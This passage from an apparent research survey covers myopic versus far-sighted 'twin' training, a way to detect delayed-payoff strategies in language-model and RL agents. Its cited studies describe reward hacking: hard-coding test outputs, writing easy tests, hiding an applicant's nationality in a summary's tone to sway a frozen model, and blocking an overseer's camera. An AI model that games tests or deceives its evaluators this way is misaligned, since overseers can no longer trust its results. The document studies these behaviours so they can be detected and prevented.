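Farquhar and colleagues conclude that myopic training with approval can prevent multi-step reward hacking even when the overseer cannot recognise the hacking. They also expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they prefer better monitoring. They see it as mainly useful for future systems whose behaviour people can no longer reliably evaluate.

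The method does nothing about reward hacks that fit within one step. In the coding task, either twin could have written code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs one by one.

The experiments are also limited because the researchers designed the tasks around strategies they already had in mind and knew which measurements would reveal them. They ran held-out tests on the code, swapped nationalities in the loan task and counted boxes in the grid world. The results show that matched training can separate the twins when a delayed-payoff strategy exists, but not how often an investigator would find one without knowing where to look.

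Myopic training also removed every delayed incentive at once. In the coding task, the code score could have rewarded the far-sighted twin both for tests that helped it understand the problem and for tests that were easy to pass. The transcripts make the second explanation much more convincing, but the researchers did not move or remove the payoff for easy tests while leaving the others in place.

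The language-model experiments are also hard to repeat exactly. They used a single model, and the researchers say the training procedure includes proprietary details they cannot share. The researchers did publish the code for the grid world.

### Longer horizons in conversation

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a longer horizon to encourage the desirable strategy of asking the user a question before attempting the task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to help with documents, code and mathematics. To score a reply, they had another language model play the user for up to w more turns, then scored the resulting conversation for task success, length and engagement. At w = 0, the score depended only on the immediate reply.

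On the document task, the researchers compared w = 1, 2 and 3 with three kinds of immediate reward, one of which was the w = 0 version of the same score. Looking further ahead generally led to better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement. They judged w = 2 the best balance between these gains and the computation needed to simulate more turns.

One example shows how the horizon changes the incentive. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words but leaves several details open. In one possible reply, the model guesses the details wrong, and in another it asks about them first. Both replies get zero if they are scored only on task success, because the first contains wrong code and the second contains none. The second reply scores slightly higher than the first at w = 0 and much higher at w = 2 and w = 3.

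So even the myopic model had a small reason to ask, and the longer horizon made that reason much stronger. This case is less clear-cut than the worked example, where the set-up action loses reward immediately. With this kind of strategy, an investigator should expect the twins to differ in how often they ask, though the myopic twin may still ask sometimes.

Wu and colleagues also tested their trained model on questions from outside its training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama model. It also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72.3% compared with 90.4%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the horizon, because they compare the trained model with the original model rather than with one trained at w = 0.

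*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) compares how single-turn and multi-turn training affect habits that developers do not want. Both kinds of training used a reward model, which is a network that predicts how much people will like a reply. In single-turn training, the model wrote one reply to an existing conversation. In multi-turn training, it continued its own conversations and earned the average score of its replies.

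Both kinds of training produced some of the same exploits, including asking several questions at once and framing questions as a list of options. This is expected of habits that raise the immediate score, since they need no later payoff. However, the two kinds of training were only loosely matched, because the multi-turn model's conversations included its own earlier replies, which could affect both what it wrote next and how the reward model scored it.

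### Discounting and the number of turns

Other researchers have changed γ to make language-model agents more efficient, without looking for hidden strategies. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, to guess a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the hidden number was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model took fewer turns, and the count moved towards roughly 5.6, which the researchers give as the optimum for binary search (halving the remaining range with each guess).

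Discounting penalizes length here, as described earlier, but binary search also depends on later reward. A first guess of 25 is no more likely to be right than a first guess of 1, but it narrows the range more. If only a correct guess earned reward, a model trained at γ = 0 would gain nothing by starting in the middle, while a model trained at γ = 1 with plenty of turns would earn as much for a slow search as for a fast one. The incentive to search efficiently is strongest somewhere in between, so a moderately short-sighted twin could learn a useful set-up action better than a fully far-sighted one.

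*ProCredit* (2026), which proposes a way to credit individual turns in agent training, compared training at γ = 0.95 with training at γ = 1. Raising γ to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in three comparisons. At γ = 0.95, episodes were 9% shorter than GRPO's for a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter for a 9-billion-parameter one. At γ = 1, they were about as long as GRPO's.

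The same penalty on length explains the shorter episodes. Even with a seemingly mild discount of 0.95, these twins differed in both episode length and success rate.

### Recommender systems

In a recommender system, a choice that pleases the user now can affect whether they stay. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. The first type likes category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. The second type likes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.81. A session continues as long as the user likes the recommendations.

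A myopic recommender chooses B because a random user has an 80% chance of liking it, compared with 52.5% for A. If a user likes each recommendation with probability p, the expected number of liked recommendations before the session ends is p/(1 − p). Always recommending B therefore gives an average of 4.01, while always recommending A gives 9.55 because users of the first type stay for a very long time.

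The far-sighted policy more than doubles the total and quickly drives away most users of the second type. The higher total alone doesn't determine whether a developer would want that. The paper also proves that the far-sighted policy's advantage can be arbitrarily large, depending on the example. These results come from calculating each policy's value, so they show the incentive but not what a trained system would learn.

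*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) did train a recommender on the discounted return of a whole session, and compared it with recommenders trained by supervised learning, including one that learned only from actions with good outcomes. The session-trained recommender did best on every estimate of long-term user satisfaction. These estimates were predictions based on an existing recommender's logs.

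The supervised recommenders had a different training objective as well as a shorter time horizon, so they were not myopic twins. A closer match would come from training the same policy-gradient system twice on the same logs, once with the full session return and once with only the immediate reward for each recommendation.

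## Can a twin trained only on immediate reward still act for the future?

Comparing the twins works only if the later payoff had no influence on the myopic one. Suppose both twins take the set-up action in 60% of episodes. The far-sighted twin may have learned the action entirely because of the later payoff, but the difference between their rates is still zero. An investigator who assumed the myopic twin was unaffected by that payoff would wrongly conclude that training had produced no delayed-payoff strategy.

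A myopic twin can still act for a delayed payoff even when its discount factor is 0. Developers may select among models by their long-run results, the algorithm may average rewards in a misleading way, or the approval reward may include the later outcome. The starting model may also have acted this way before the twin's training began.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

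In the worked example, the incentive to take the set-up action is present for both twins, because the action adds 2 to the episode's total reward. Setting γ to 0 is supposed to hide this incentive from the myopic twin. In the auction task, the incentive to take turns was present, but the far-sighted agents did not pursue it. It is hard to say whether training had revealed it to them, since a learner can also fail because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck.

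Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", which are tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A game against one's own last move

The main unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the one before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
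|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always earns 1/2 less at the current step and adds 1 to the next reward. Its net value is therefore −1/2 + γ, which is positive only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent can't see its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

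A learner trained at γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Krueger and colleagues first tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with γ = 0, and it passed with almost no sign of the hidden incentive.

They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies from the best 20%, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers judged each learner only by its reward at the last of the T steps. Each learner still trained at γ = 0, but many of these populations learned to cooperate.

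This happens because selection between learners forms an *outer loop* around ordinary training. A learner that has been cooperating earns 0 at the last step, while one that has been defecting earns −1/2, so the cooperator is more likely to survive. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with short intervals, which make selection more frequent.

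Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, where each selection step uses only one reward. In the paper's example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces a second learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the second learner also earns 1/2 because its last move was cooperative, but the first now earns −1/2. Once both have defected twice, they each earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors.

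A second unit test shows the same effect without reinforcement learning. A model predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so its best guess for both is 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step, but adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now. Ordinary gradient descent kept the guess low, but population-based training often raised it.

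### How Q-learning can cooperate at γ = 0

Krueger and colleagues also found a failure with no outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action. At γ = 0, this estimate was the average reward the action had earned so far. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the action with the highest estimate.

In three of the five runs the researchers show, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. If its previous action had been equally likely to be cooperation or defection, it would have defected, because defecting would have earned an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2.

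The averages are misleading because the agent tends to repeat itself. While it is mostly cooperating, its cooperative moves earn about 0. Its occasional random defections earn +1/2 and slowly raise the average for defecting. Once that average is higher, the agent switches to defecting. Its first defection earns +1/2, but each later one earns −1/2, so the average for defecting soon falls. The agent has made few cooperative moves in the meantime, so the average for cooperating has hardly changed. When the average for defecting drops below it, the agent goes back to cooperating.

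The reported values fit this account. In the cooperating runs, both averages were about −0.07. A defection earns +1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, so an average of −0.07 means that only about 43% of defections followed cooperation. By the same reasoning, about 93% of cooperative moves followed cooperation. The agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so these percentages imply that it cooperated about 86% of the time. If each move had been independent of the last, the same amount of cooperation would have given defecting an average of +0.36 and cooperating −0.14, and the agent would have learned to defect.

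This failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers started the agent with an artificial memory of a bad defection and set its previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. When it did learn to cooperate, it kept cooperating through much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

Pricing algorithms can show a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies Q-learning sellers that update only the value of the price they just charged. A seller has mostly tried the high price when its rival was also charging it, so its estimate for that price stays high even during a price war, and eventually both sellers return to it. If the sellers update the values of all prices at every step, this link between the two sellers' prices disappears.

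*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found high prices among simpler algorithms that estimate demand and then choose the best price. The sellers explored independently and had no way of punishing a rival, but their prices still became correlated. A myopic twin may therefore reach high prices in an auction or pricing task without foresight. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other, and "spurious" collusion, where they fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

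Policy-gradient training is less vulnerable. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith is unsure whether such training might reinforce whatever a learner does after a lucky start. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the agent receives the bonus for having cooperated last time whichever action it takes now. The bonus can distort a single update, but over many updates it favours neither action.

### Context swapping and its limits

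Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to remove these incentives. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy, which is a competitor, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

For swapping to work against an outer loop, there must be more learners than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy it has already influenced. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent selection. With T = 1, ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learning agents passed every test with swapping.

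Swapping did not help in the paper's content-recommendation experiment, where the copies diverged and the best behaviour could differ between them. Language-model agents would probably have the same problem, since two half-finished software projects soon need different next steps. Swapping also does not remove a habit that every learner already has.

### Approval that contains the later outcome

An approval reward can bring the later payoff back into myopic training. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried two approval rewards for the model's summary of an application. One was a language model's rating of the summary. The other was the result of a loan decision that a frozen model made using the summary.

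With the second method, the myopic model quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through how positive or negative the summary sounded, which swayed the frozen model's decision. When the researchers swapped the nationality, the decision changed, as it had for the far-sighted twin. An investigator comparing the two models would have found that both used nationality and might have concluded that the delayed reward made no difference.

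If the overseer in the worked example let the episode continue and used the observed 3 as the approval for the set-up action, training at γ = 0 would reinforce that action as strongly as ordinary training does.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | How the later outcome can influence the early action |
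|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only through their own prediction |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Only through their own prediction |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Through a forecast that the overseer may not understand |
| Finishes the task themselves and measures the result | Directly, if the action can steer the overseer |
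| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Directly, as far as the simulator is accurate |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Directly, as in ordinary training |

With a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and bid up the approval. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing why the forecast was high.

The frozen-model experiment is clear evidence that outcome-based approval can contaminate a myopic twin, but nobody has measured how quickly the problem grows along this range. Heath tested approval from learned classifiers and left approval based on simulated outcomes for future work.

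### Choosing models by long-run results

Keeping the myopic model with the highest full-episode return is also an outer loop, and it can favor the set-up action even with only a few candidates. Suppose each independent myopic run has a 5% chance of producing a model that takes the set-up action, and that this action gives the highest full-episode return. Picking the best of 5 runs then has about a 23% chance of selecting such a model, and picking the best of 20 has about a 64% chance. Choosing the learning rate or the stopping point by full-episode return has a similar effect.

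Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection by researchers is much weaker than gradient descent and can be ignored when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model. That seems reasonable for a complex strategy that almost never arises by chance. But a twin comparison often concerns a single simple action, which can arise by chance much more easily.

### Habits from earlier training

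A language model has usually learned to look ahead before the twin experiment begins. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. Next-token training also isn't completely short-sighted. Carlsmith notes that the standard transformer architecture gives a model an incentive to do some processing at one token that helps it predict later ones.

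Some developers now deliberately train models over longer spans. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training in which a model attempts the same task over several episodes and can see the full record of its earlier attempts. A myopic twin that started from such a model could still explore in early attempts to do better in later ones.

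*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a model can know about delayed effects before it is trained to act on them. In the paper, an agent buys stock for a simulated business, where running out drives customers away later. The model recognised the effects of running out in 84.7% of cases before training and 85.6% afterwards, but after training it acted more consistently to protect customers. The later reward seems to have taught this model to use knowledge it already had, so a myopic twin would have that knowledge too.

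Starting behaviour also varies widely between models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured how often seven language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With no record of earlier rounds, the rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemma-3-12B to 81.7% for Mistral-7B. The rate could also change sharply with the number of past rounds shown. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time when shown one past round and 23.4% when shown ten. Some of this cooperation may come from a habit of being agreeable and have little to do with future rewards, but it would still affect a comparison of twins.

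Short-sighted training can remove a behaviour the agent already had. Farquhar and colleagues started an agent in the camera grid world from a policy that always blocked the camera. Short-sighted training with approval removed the blocking in about as many steps as it had taken to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

This requires the habit to earn less immediate reward than the alternatives. If a set-up action doesn't lower immediate reward, as with the trivial tests in the coding task, training doesn't push the myopic twin to drop it. Very strong habits can also take a long time to disappear. For a choice between two actions, the basic policy-gradient update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the habitual action. The update is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, because the model so rarely tries the other action.

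### Spillover and luck

Rewards earned in one situation can also change a network's behavior in other situations that use the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured this effect in language models that learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored. Training on one prompt could make an exploit more or less likely on another when the prompts shared parameters, but had no effect when each prompt had its own.

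A myopic twin could pick up a set-up action from tasks where that action earns immediate reward. For example, double-checking a file might earn immediate reward in some tasks, but in another task slightly reduce immediate reward and increase later reward. The twin may carry the habit over to that task, even though it was never trained on the later reward.

A twin can also act for the future by chance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that accidental discoveries are possible, and a twin trained with one seed may happen to settle on a set-up action that makes no difference to immediate reward.

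### How likely is contamination in practice?

Sceptics can reply that researchers have rarely shown a learner acting for rewards beyond its horizon without an outer loop. The Q-learning result depended on a special starting point, and the pricing results involve several learners adapting to one another. Plain policy-gradient training passed the unit tests. Training at γ = 0 should also steadily weaken whatever in the network makes a model look ahead, if looking ahead reduces the model's immediate reward.

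The reply is fairly convincing for a small agent trained from random weights. It is much weaker for a language model, which may already have learned to plan ahead in earlier training and need not lose that habit if it doesn't reduce immediate reward. The reply also doesn't cover outcome-based approval, where reward hacking returned even without an outer loop. For twins made from a language model, contamination therefore seems more likely to come from inherited habits and later outcomes leaking into the reward than from the unusual learning dynamics in the unit tests.

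### Testing a myopic twin before using it

An investigator can start by checking the code, changing a late reward in a recorded episode and recomputing the update. If γ is 0, the training signal for earlier actions should not change. Even a one-step error matters, because an agent in the prisoner's dilemma test will learn to cooperate if the code credits each action with the next step's reward. Heath's code tests that rewards stay matched to their steps after the program splits up the episodes. The investigator must also check approval rewards, which may contain the later outcome before the update begins.

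The next step is to run the full training procedure, including any selection between models, on the prisoner's dilemma test. Krueger and colleagues provide variants in which cooperating leaves immediate reward unchanged or raises it slightly. A myopic learner should defect in the original game and cooperate when cooperating raises immediate reward. If it defects there too, it may not have learned enough. Several seeds are necessary, because a procedure that fails in a third of runs would still pass five times in a row about 13% of the time. With ten runs, this falls to about 2%.

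Passing a toy test doesn't guarantee a clean twin in the real task, so the investigator should also test for contamination there:

- Measure how often the starting model takes the set-up action, and keep measuring during myopic training. A rate that stays high from the beginning suggests an inherited habit, while a rising rate means that something in the training is teaching the action.
- Train the myopic twin a second time with the later payoff given regardless of the set-up action. If the payoff cannot influence the twin, the action should be about equally common in both versions. A clear difference points to a leak, though an inherited habit would appear in both and go unnoticed.
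- Start another copy from a model that already uses the strategy, and check whether myopic training removes it.
- Save a state, try each available action from it and compare the rewards that the training code assigns. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* uses a similar method, running several continuations from the same state with the same later random events. Any reward due to earlier actions is then the same for every continuation and cancels out.
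- Change what the model is told about the future. *Coopshift* (2026) gave language models the same payoffs and the same history, then said either that the round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. If a myopic twin takes the set-up action only when told that more steps will follow, its behaviour still depends on the future.

The last test needs careful wording. The *Coopshift* prompt about future rounds also included an instruction to maximise long-run points and a statement that the model's actions would be visible later, so the model may have been responding to any of the three. The same instructions also raised cooperation in some games and models and lowered it in others. An investigator should therefore change only the number of remaining steps and look for either an increase or a decrease in the set-up action.

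## Can the method detect preparation inside a network?

The twins described so far differed in their actions, but a language model can also prepare for later text in its internal computations, without any visible set-up action. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used matched training to look for this. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another so that errors on later tokens could not shape what it computed at earlier ones.

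Both were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At each token, a transformer computes *hidden states*, lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. It uses them to predict the next token, and can also use them at later positions through a mechanism called attention. The *loss* measures how poor the predictions are, so lower is better.

Hidden states often contain information that helps predict later tokens. The researchers considered two explanations for this. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes something for the present prediction that also happens to help later.

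*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) discusses the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might pre-cache by working out "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", although it doesn't need "Austin" to predict "is". Recognising that the sentence states a fact about a place would be a breadcrumb, because it could help predict both "is" and "Austin".

### Which training signals the myopic twin loses

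Ordinary training adds up the losses at all n positions and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but the training signal is easier to follow if each position i has its own copy, θ(i). If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j, the gradient that training follows is

Σ (i = 1 to n) Σ (j = i to n) ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i)

Each term measures how the computation at position i affects the loss at position j. There are no terms with j smaller than i, because a transformer reads from left to right. *Myopic gradient descent* keeps the terms with j = i and removes those with j greater than i. For a text with three positions, this gives:

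| Computation at | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Position 2 | No effect | Kept | Removed |
| Position 3 | No effect | No effect | Kept |

With 64 positions, training keeps 64 terms of the gradient and removes 2,016, but the removed terms don't necessarily make up most of it. In a 410-million-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found that the kept part was larger than the removed part throughout training.

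The myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but the code gives later positions a copy that blocks gradients. The model can therefore use breadcrumbs but has no direct incentive to pre-cache. The researchers prove that this procedure converges to a myopic solution under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Real networks do not have such simple losses, so the proof supports the idea but does not guarantee that they will converge to a myopic solution.

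### A task that requires preparation

The *myopia gap* is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. Researchers estimate it by training both twins and subtracting the ordinary twin's loss from the myopic twin's.

The first test used a task designed to make pre-caching valuable. At each position, the model received a random number x and a signal that was on with probability p. The correct output was x when the signal was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten values of x when it was on.

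A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing one sine at each position in its first layer and adding up ten of them in its second. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current output, so myopic training does not reward computing it in advance. The myopic model would have to compute all ten sines at once when the signal came on.

The table gives the loss divided by p, along with the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

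| p | Chance the sine is never needed | Ordinary model | Myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little about the sums. The ordinary model learned to prepare even at p = 0.01, where the preparation was usually wasted. The researchers found the sine of the present number in the ordinary model's hidden states after the first layer, which supports the explanation that the model was pre-caching.

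A multiplication task gave a similar result. The researchers padded the numbers with extra zeros, which gave the model more positions to compute in before answering. With more padding, the ordinary model improved, but the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Its training didn't reward using the extra positions to prepare the answer, and the researchers think the longer input also made the relevant digits harder to find.

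### Ordinary text and the hidden trade-off

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from random weights on 4.6 million 64-token passages of ordinary text. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A model that could not read any past states reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the past, and the researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of that benefit.

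A small gap does not necessarily mean that the ordinary model prepares very little. As the paper's appendix explains, the gap combines a gain and a loss:

myopia gap = c + d

Here c is zero or negative and measures how much the myopic model gains on present tokens by ignoring later ones. The term d is zero or positive and measures how much worse the myopic model does on later tokens because it did not prepare. A gap of 0.12 could come from c = −0.01 and d = 0.13, or from c = −1 and d = 1.12. In the second case, the ordinary model would give up a lot of accuracy on present tokens to prepare for later ones.

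The GPT-2 twins showed some sign of this trade-off. On text from a book, the myopic model did better at the beginning of a passage, when there was little earlier text to use, but soon fell behind.

Measuring c directly would require a separate optimisation for each position, so the researchers used a measure that takes less computation, the *local myopia bonus*. They froze the ordinary model and trained a new network that read all its past states from the frozen one. The new network did not have to prepare anything, so it could use its full capacity to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's 3.28.

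This suggests that ordinary GPT-2 lost little accuracy on the current prediction by preparing for later tokens. The true reduction could be somewhat larger, because it is defined by comparison with the best possible replacement network, which training may not have found.

The same problem can arise when twins learn to act. Suppose a set-up action reduces reward by 1 immediately and raises it by 1.1 later. A far-sighted twin with no discounting should always take the action, while a twin trained at γ = 0 should never take it, yet their total rewards would differ by only 0.1. Investigators should therefore compare the twins' early and later rewards separately, as well as their totals.

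### Does preparation grow with model size?

Wu and colleagues also trained twins from Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They took this as evidence that larger models pre-cache more.

These runs are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 runs. The researchers did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started both twins from an ordinarily trained model. The myopic twin may have kept some of the preparation learned in that earlier training, which would make the gap too small. The gap may instead be too large for the larger models if the change of training method disrupted them more.

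Later results suggest that size is not the only factor. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers on children's stories with ten seeds. The average loss was 2.53 for the ordinary models and 3.29 for the myopic ones. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the GPT-2 gap of 0.12, even though these models were much smaller. The text and the amount of training also differed, so the GPT-2 gap should not be treated as typical of small language models.

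The myopic models still learned simple grammar. The researchers could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from both kinds of model about equally well, so most of the extra loss must have come from something else.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete for the same hidden state. They added a second slot after each token so that each task could have its own. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a 53-million-parameter model and by 0.068 in a 1.68-billion-parameter one.

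The second slot also gave the model more computation, so a control model had the same extra computation but no separation. Its loss fell by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separation itself therefore lowered loss by about 0.02 at every size, and the benefit's growth with model size seems to have come from the extra computation. Most of these comparisons used one seed, but separation also helped in a three-seed check at 131 million parameters.

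*LightMTP* (2026) reports a related trade-off in models trained to predict several tokens ahead. Their hidden states generally contained more information about later tokens but became less useful for predicting the next one.

### What myopic training does not block

Rofin and colleagues show that later losses can still influence earlier computations in a myopic model. Suppose a feature is useless at position 3 but helps with the immediate prediction at position 20. Training will teach the model to compute it at position 20. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, it may also compute the feature at position 3, where later positions can read it. The researchers call this *circuit sharing*.

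The researchers tested it by using separate weights for the early and late parts of a sequence. In two simple tasks, the model represented features with no immediate use worst when they removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing. Allowing either one improved the representation.

Circuit sharing could not always replace pre-caching. In one task, the model had to find which token most often followed the letter A in a random list. To do this, it had to first mark each token that came after an A and then count the marked tokens. Ordinary models reached 99% accuracy and myopic models 76%. Marking the tokens did not help predict the random list, so myopic training did not directly reward this step.

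### Planning ahead is not always pre-caching

Several recent studies have looked for plans inside trained models. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it causes the model to produce that word later and shapes the words that come before it. They gave Qwen-3 models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model had an internal feature for "accountant" that made "an" more likely than "a". Switching off such features made the model worse at choosing "an". But even this model seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

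In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found wider evidence of planning in 23 open models, starting at 1 billion parameters. They changed a model's hidden state at the end of a couplet's first line, which altered the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The two studies measured planning differently, so they do not directly contradict each other about the model size at which it begins.

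Reading a future word from a hidden state is weaker evidence. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced that state with one from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models still relied on the rhyming word itself.

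None of these three studies trained a myopic twin, so they cannot show whether later losses taught the model to plan. In the "accountant" example, the planned word immediately helps the model choose "an". A myopic model could therefore learn the same plan without pre-caching.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) made one twin more far-sighted instead of more short-sighted. That twin learned to predict several tokens ahead, while the other learned to predict only the next token. The researchers found no consistent difference in how far ahead the models' internal computations reached. The task mattered more. Information about later steps fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens in an artificial grammar, but stayed high in a path-finding task. Ordinary next-token training already lets later losses shape earlier states, so it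 can produce preparation for later tokens when the task rewards it.

### How this differs from learning to act for later reward

In next-token training, the text is fixed, so a model's prediction at one position does not change which tokens come next. Later losses can only change how the model processes the text. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an early action can change what happens later. Pre-caching is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a delayed-payoff strategy.

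Setting γ to 0 does not prevent pre-caching either. When a reward reinforces an action at step 4, the update can pass through attention and change the hidden states at step 1 if both steps are in the same context. Myopic gradient descent blocks that path, but with γ = 1 the reward at step 4 can still reinforce the action at step 1.

| Training | Later rewards reinforce earlier actions | Earlier hidden states learn to help later actions |
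|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, ordinary gradients | Yes | Yes |
| γ = 0, ordinary gradients | No | Yes |
| γ = 1, myopic gradients | Yes | Only through shared weights |
| γ = 0, myopic gradients | No | Only through shared weights |

An investigator looking for set-up actions should usually change γ without blocking the gradients through attention. Blocking them would make the myopic twin worse at processing text, and the twins could then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the later payoff.

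Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may also encourage more internal planning than next-token training does. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during next-token training, the text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. They did not test this idea by training models both ways.

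## How do the different states the twins visit distort the comparison?

In reinforcement learning, a model's early actions affect which states it reaches later. Twins that act differently therefore spend their time in different states. If a harmful action is common only in some of those states, one twin will take it more often overall, even if both would take it equally often in any given state.

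### How visits enter a behavioural rate

A policy's *visitation distribution* gives the share of its steps that it spends in each state. For episodes of T steps, the share for state s is

d(s) = (1/T) · Σ (t = 1 to T) P(the state at step t is s)

To estimate it, an investigator can run many episodes, count the steps spent in s and divide by the total number of steps. The overall rate of an action a is then

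rate of a = Σ (over all states s) d(s) · π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Two twins can differ in this rate because they act differently in the same states, because they visit different states, or both.

Here is an invented example in which only the visits matter:

| | Far-sighted twin | Myopic twin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action in ordinary states | 2% | 2% |
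| Harmful action in states after the set-up | 40% | 40% |
| Share of steps spent after the set-up | 30% | 1% |
| Overall rate of the harmful action | 13.4% | 2.4% |

The far-sighted twin's rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% = 13.4%, and the myopic twin's is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.4%. In any given state, the twins take the harmful action equally often, but someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the far-sighted twin had become more willing to cause harm.

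The same policy in the same environment would visit the same states, so the twins must differ in some other action that leads to the post-set-up states, most likely the set-up action itself.

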